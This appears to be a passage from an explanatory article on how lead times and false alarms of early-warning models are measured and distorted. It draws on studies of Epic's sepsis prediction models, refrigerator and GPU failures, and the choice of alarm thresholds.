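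Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then looked at the timing. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same medical center, 3,766 of them with sepsis, from a period that overlaps with the earlier study. For each hospitalization they took the model's highest score up to a cutoff, and they moved the cutoff progressively earlier:

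| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, the first sign of treatment (an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test) came before the patient met the formal criteria.

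Ordering antibiotics can raise the model's score, since antibiotics are one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor orders them at 14:00, the score passes the threshold at 14:20, and the patient meets the criteria for sepsis at 14:55. The alarm precedes the formal onset by 35 minutes, but it comes 20 minutes after the doctor acted.

Part of the fall in AUROC occurs because an earlier cutoff leaves the model with less data, which would hurt any predictor. To estimate this effect, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that does not use clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so Epic's model probably relied on what clinicians had already done. The comparison may also be unfair to both models. Half of the septic patients met the criteria within 5 hours, while patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours. If their whole stay counted,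 their scores had many more chances to reach a high value.

An alarm may come late even if it precedes the formal onset and the first order. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read about real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met Sepsis-3, a widely used definition of sepsis. By that standard, an alarm two hours before onset is five hours late. Dutta, McMurry and Tasi found that the lead time of a newer version of Epic's model also changes with the definition of sepsis.

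Alarms can be useful even if their timing is poor on average. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports a randomized trial of 598 emergency patients in 2019. Patients whose staff saw the alerts received antibiotics sooner than those whose alerts were silenced, and they spent more of the next 28 days out of the hospital. A trial like this measures the benefit directly, without needing a lead time. Epic also told Becker's Hospital Review that organizations with different workflows had published positive results.

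### A better model, with leads that depend on the hospital

Epic released a redesigned version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own records. AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Counting only predictions made before clinicians had acted lowered the range slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the new version seems to detect some cases before the staff do.

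Its lead times are less informative:

| Health system | AUROC before clinicians acted | Median lead over clinicians | Median time from arrival to sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 8.7 hours |
| Oregon | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 7.2 hours |
| MetroHealth | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 4.9 hours |
| Emory | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 3.7 hours |

Michigan has the lowest AUROC and by far the longest lead. The leads follow the time to sepsis in the last column, because the model can't warn eight hours ahead if a patient develops sepsis four hours after arrival. Four sites are too few to establish a pattern, and the paper's text gives 10.3 hours as the longest time to sepsis, which doesn't match its table. But comparing the leads without accounting for the time available would make the model look five times better in Michigan than at Emory.

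### First alarm, or an alarm that stays on

The lead time also depends on which alarm counts. The model in *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass, 2026) estimates the probability that a refrigerator will soon fail, partly from its own recent estimates. An alarm is on while that probability exceeds a threshold. Benamirouche, Ziou and Fass count a failure as detected only if the alarm stays on without a break until the failure, and they measure the lead time from when it last came on.

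Suppose a machine fails at hour 100. Its alarm is on from hour 10 to 12, from hour 60 to 87, and from hour 90 until the failure. Four reasonable rules give four leads:

| Alarm that counts | Time of the warning | Lead |
|---|---|---|
| The first one ever | Hour 10 | 90 hours |
| The first one in the last 48 hours | Hour 60 | 40 hours |
| The first one to last 12 hours, once it has done so | Hour 72 | 28 hours |
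| The one that stays on until the failure | Hour 90 | 10 hours |

The first rule credits the detector with a 90-hour warning for what may well have been a false alarm. The last rule avoids that, but it would count the failure as missed if the alarm dropped out for a few minutes at hour 99. It also depends on hindsight, since an operator at hour 90 can't know that the alarm will last. Apart from responding to every alarm, the 12-hour rule is the only one of the four that an operator could apply without knowing when the machine will fail.

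None of these rules excludes a detector that is always on. Under the strict rule, an alarm that starts at hour 0 and never stops gets the longest possible lead, 100 hours.

### Failures without a precursor

As with the sudden attacks on the power grid, a short lead may mean there was nothing to detect earlier. Bidollahkhani, Nordsiek and Kunkel (2026), in *When GPUs Fail Quietly*, studied graphics processors (GPUs) at a computing center in Göttingen that suddenly became unreachable, a failure known as falling off the bus. They found seven incidents, five with complete data. Temperature, power and load often looked normal up to the failure, and then the readings disappeared.

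An alarm for missing readings can still be useful. In June 2025, the center's routine health check detected one of these failures many hours after the readings had vanished. Such an alarm would have shortened that delay, but it would have had no lead time because the GPU had already failed.

Bidollahkhani and colleagues do report some positive leads, but they measured them to what they call weak events, not to these failures. In a weak event, a signal based mainly on memory temperature stays unusually high. With 1% of the data flagged, detectors that used only GPU readings had a median lead of zero. When an isolation forest also received signals about the monitoring system, such as missing samples, its median lead rose to 15 minutes and its average to 70. The researchers say weak events represent gradual drift, so these figures don't show that anyone can predict a sudden detachment.

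Five incidents can't prove that no precursor exists either. The center's data had one reading every ten minutes, which could easily miss a disturbance that lasted a minute or two. A different sensor might also pick up a precursor that temperature and power don't show. Still, a benchmark that mixes sudden and gradual failures should report lead times for each separately, or a change in the mix will look like a change in the detector's performance.

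### Checking a lead-time claim

Anyone who chooses the threshold after seeing the failures can usually lengthen the lead times or remove false alarms. Benamirouche and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each refrigerator, between 0.50 and 0.73, to maximize detection while minimizing false alarms. They also varied the amount of smoothing. An operator would have to choose both before the first failure, so the results may be too optimistic. The refrigerators were also simulated.

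A threshold fixed beforehand can still fail on new data. On the second bearing collection, Sánchez Andreu examined thresholds set to flag 0.1% of the baseline. The network flagged 0.05%, 0.5% and 16.6% of later normal data from the three recordings. A threshold that was too low for new data may also explain why the PRONOSTIA alarms came so soon after the baseline ended.

The leads should also be compared with those of an alarm that uses only a clock. For sepsis, the simplest such alarm flags every patient on arrival. Its median lead over the formal onset at the four health systems would be 3.7 to 8.7 hours, similar to the 1.9 to 10.3 hours that Wong, Currey and colleagues report for Epic's new version. But only 2% to 6% of the patients flagged on arrival would develop sepsis, compared with 13% to 26% of those flagged by the model. For bearings, a clock alarm could sound after a fixed number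 of minutes, chosen using data from other bearings. Sánchez Andreu doesn't report such a comparison, so it's unclear how much of the 74-minute lead a clock could match.

Counting missed cases can greatly change the median lead time. In Michigan, the new sepsis model had a median lead of 7.3 hours over the formal onset, but only among the cases it caught. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded the 30% of septic patients who met the criteria before the model could make a reliable prediction, then set the threshold to catch 60% of the rest. The model therefore warned of about 42% of all cases. If the others are counted as having zero lead, the median is zero. Excluding the early cases is reasonable when judging the model, because it could not have warned of them, but a hospital still needs to know how many there are.

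Leaving out misses can also make a better detector look worse. Benamirouche and colleagues first applied a general model to ten refrigerators with 59 failures, then adapted it to each one:

| | General model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, range over refrigerators | 0.526–0.818 | 0.923–1.000 |
| Failures detected | 36 | 54 |
| False alarms | 24 | 13 |
| Mean lead, detected failures | 132.8 hours | 101.2 hours |
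| Mean lead, misses counted as zero | 81 hours | 93 hours |

AUROC rose while the published mean lead fell by more than 31 hours. Benamirouche and colleagues conclude that the alarms start closer to the failure, but the mean could have fallen without any alarm starting later. If the 36 failures that the general model detected kept their leads, an average lead of 38 hours for the other 18 failures would explain the whole drop. The comparison is reversed in the last row, which is calculated from the published means.

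False alarms have to be counted over the same period as lead times. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which evaluates the new Epic model, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospitalizations. They first gave each patient one score, as is usual. For septic patients they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest of the whole stay. An alarm 20 hours before sepsis therefore counted as neither a warning nor a false alarm. Scored this way, the model had an AUROC of 0.86.

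They then assessed the model every hour by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, so alarms raised earlier than that in septic patients also counted as false. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and the share of correct alarms fell from 14.5% to 4%, or 24 false alarms for each correct one. The fall isn't inevitable, since a similar analysis with a 12-hour limit gave AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 at the four health systems with locally tuned models.

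Many hospitals mute a patient's alarm for some hours after it sounds, to spare staff repeated alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUROC fell further, to 0.53. They suggest that early false alarms, which are common in patients who later develop sepsis, triggered the mute and so silenced alarms that would have sounded closer to onset.
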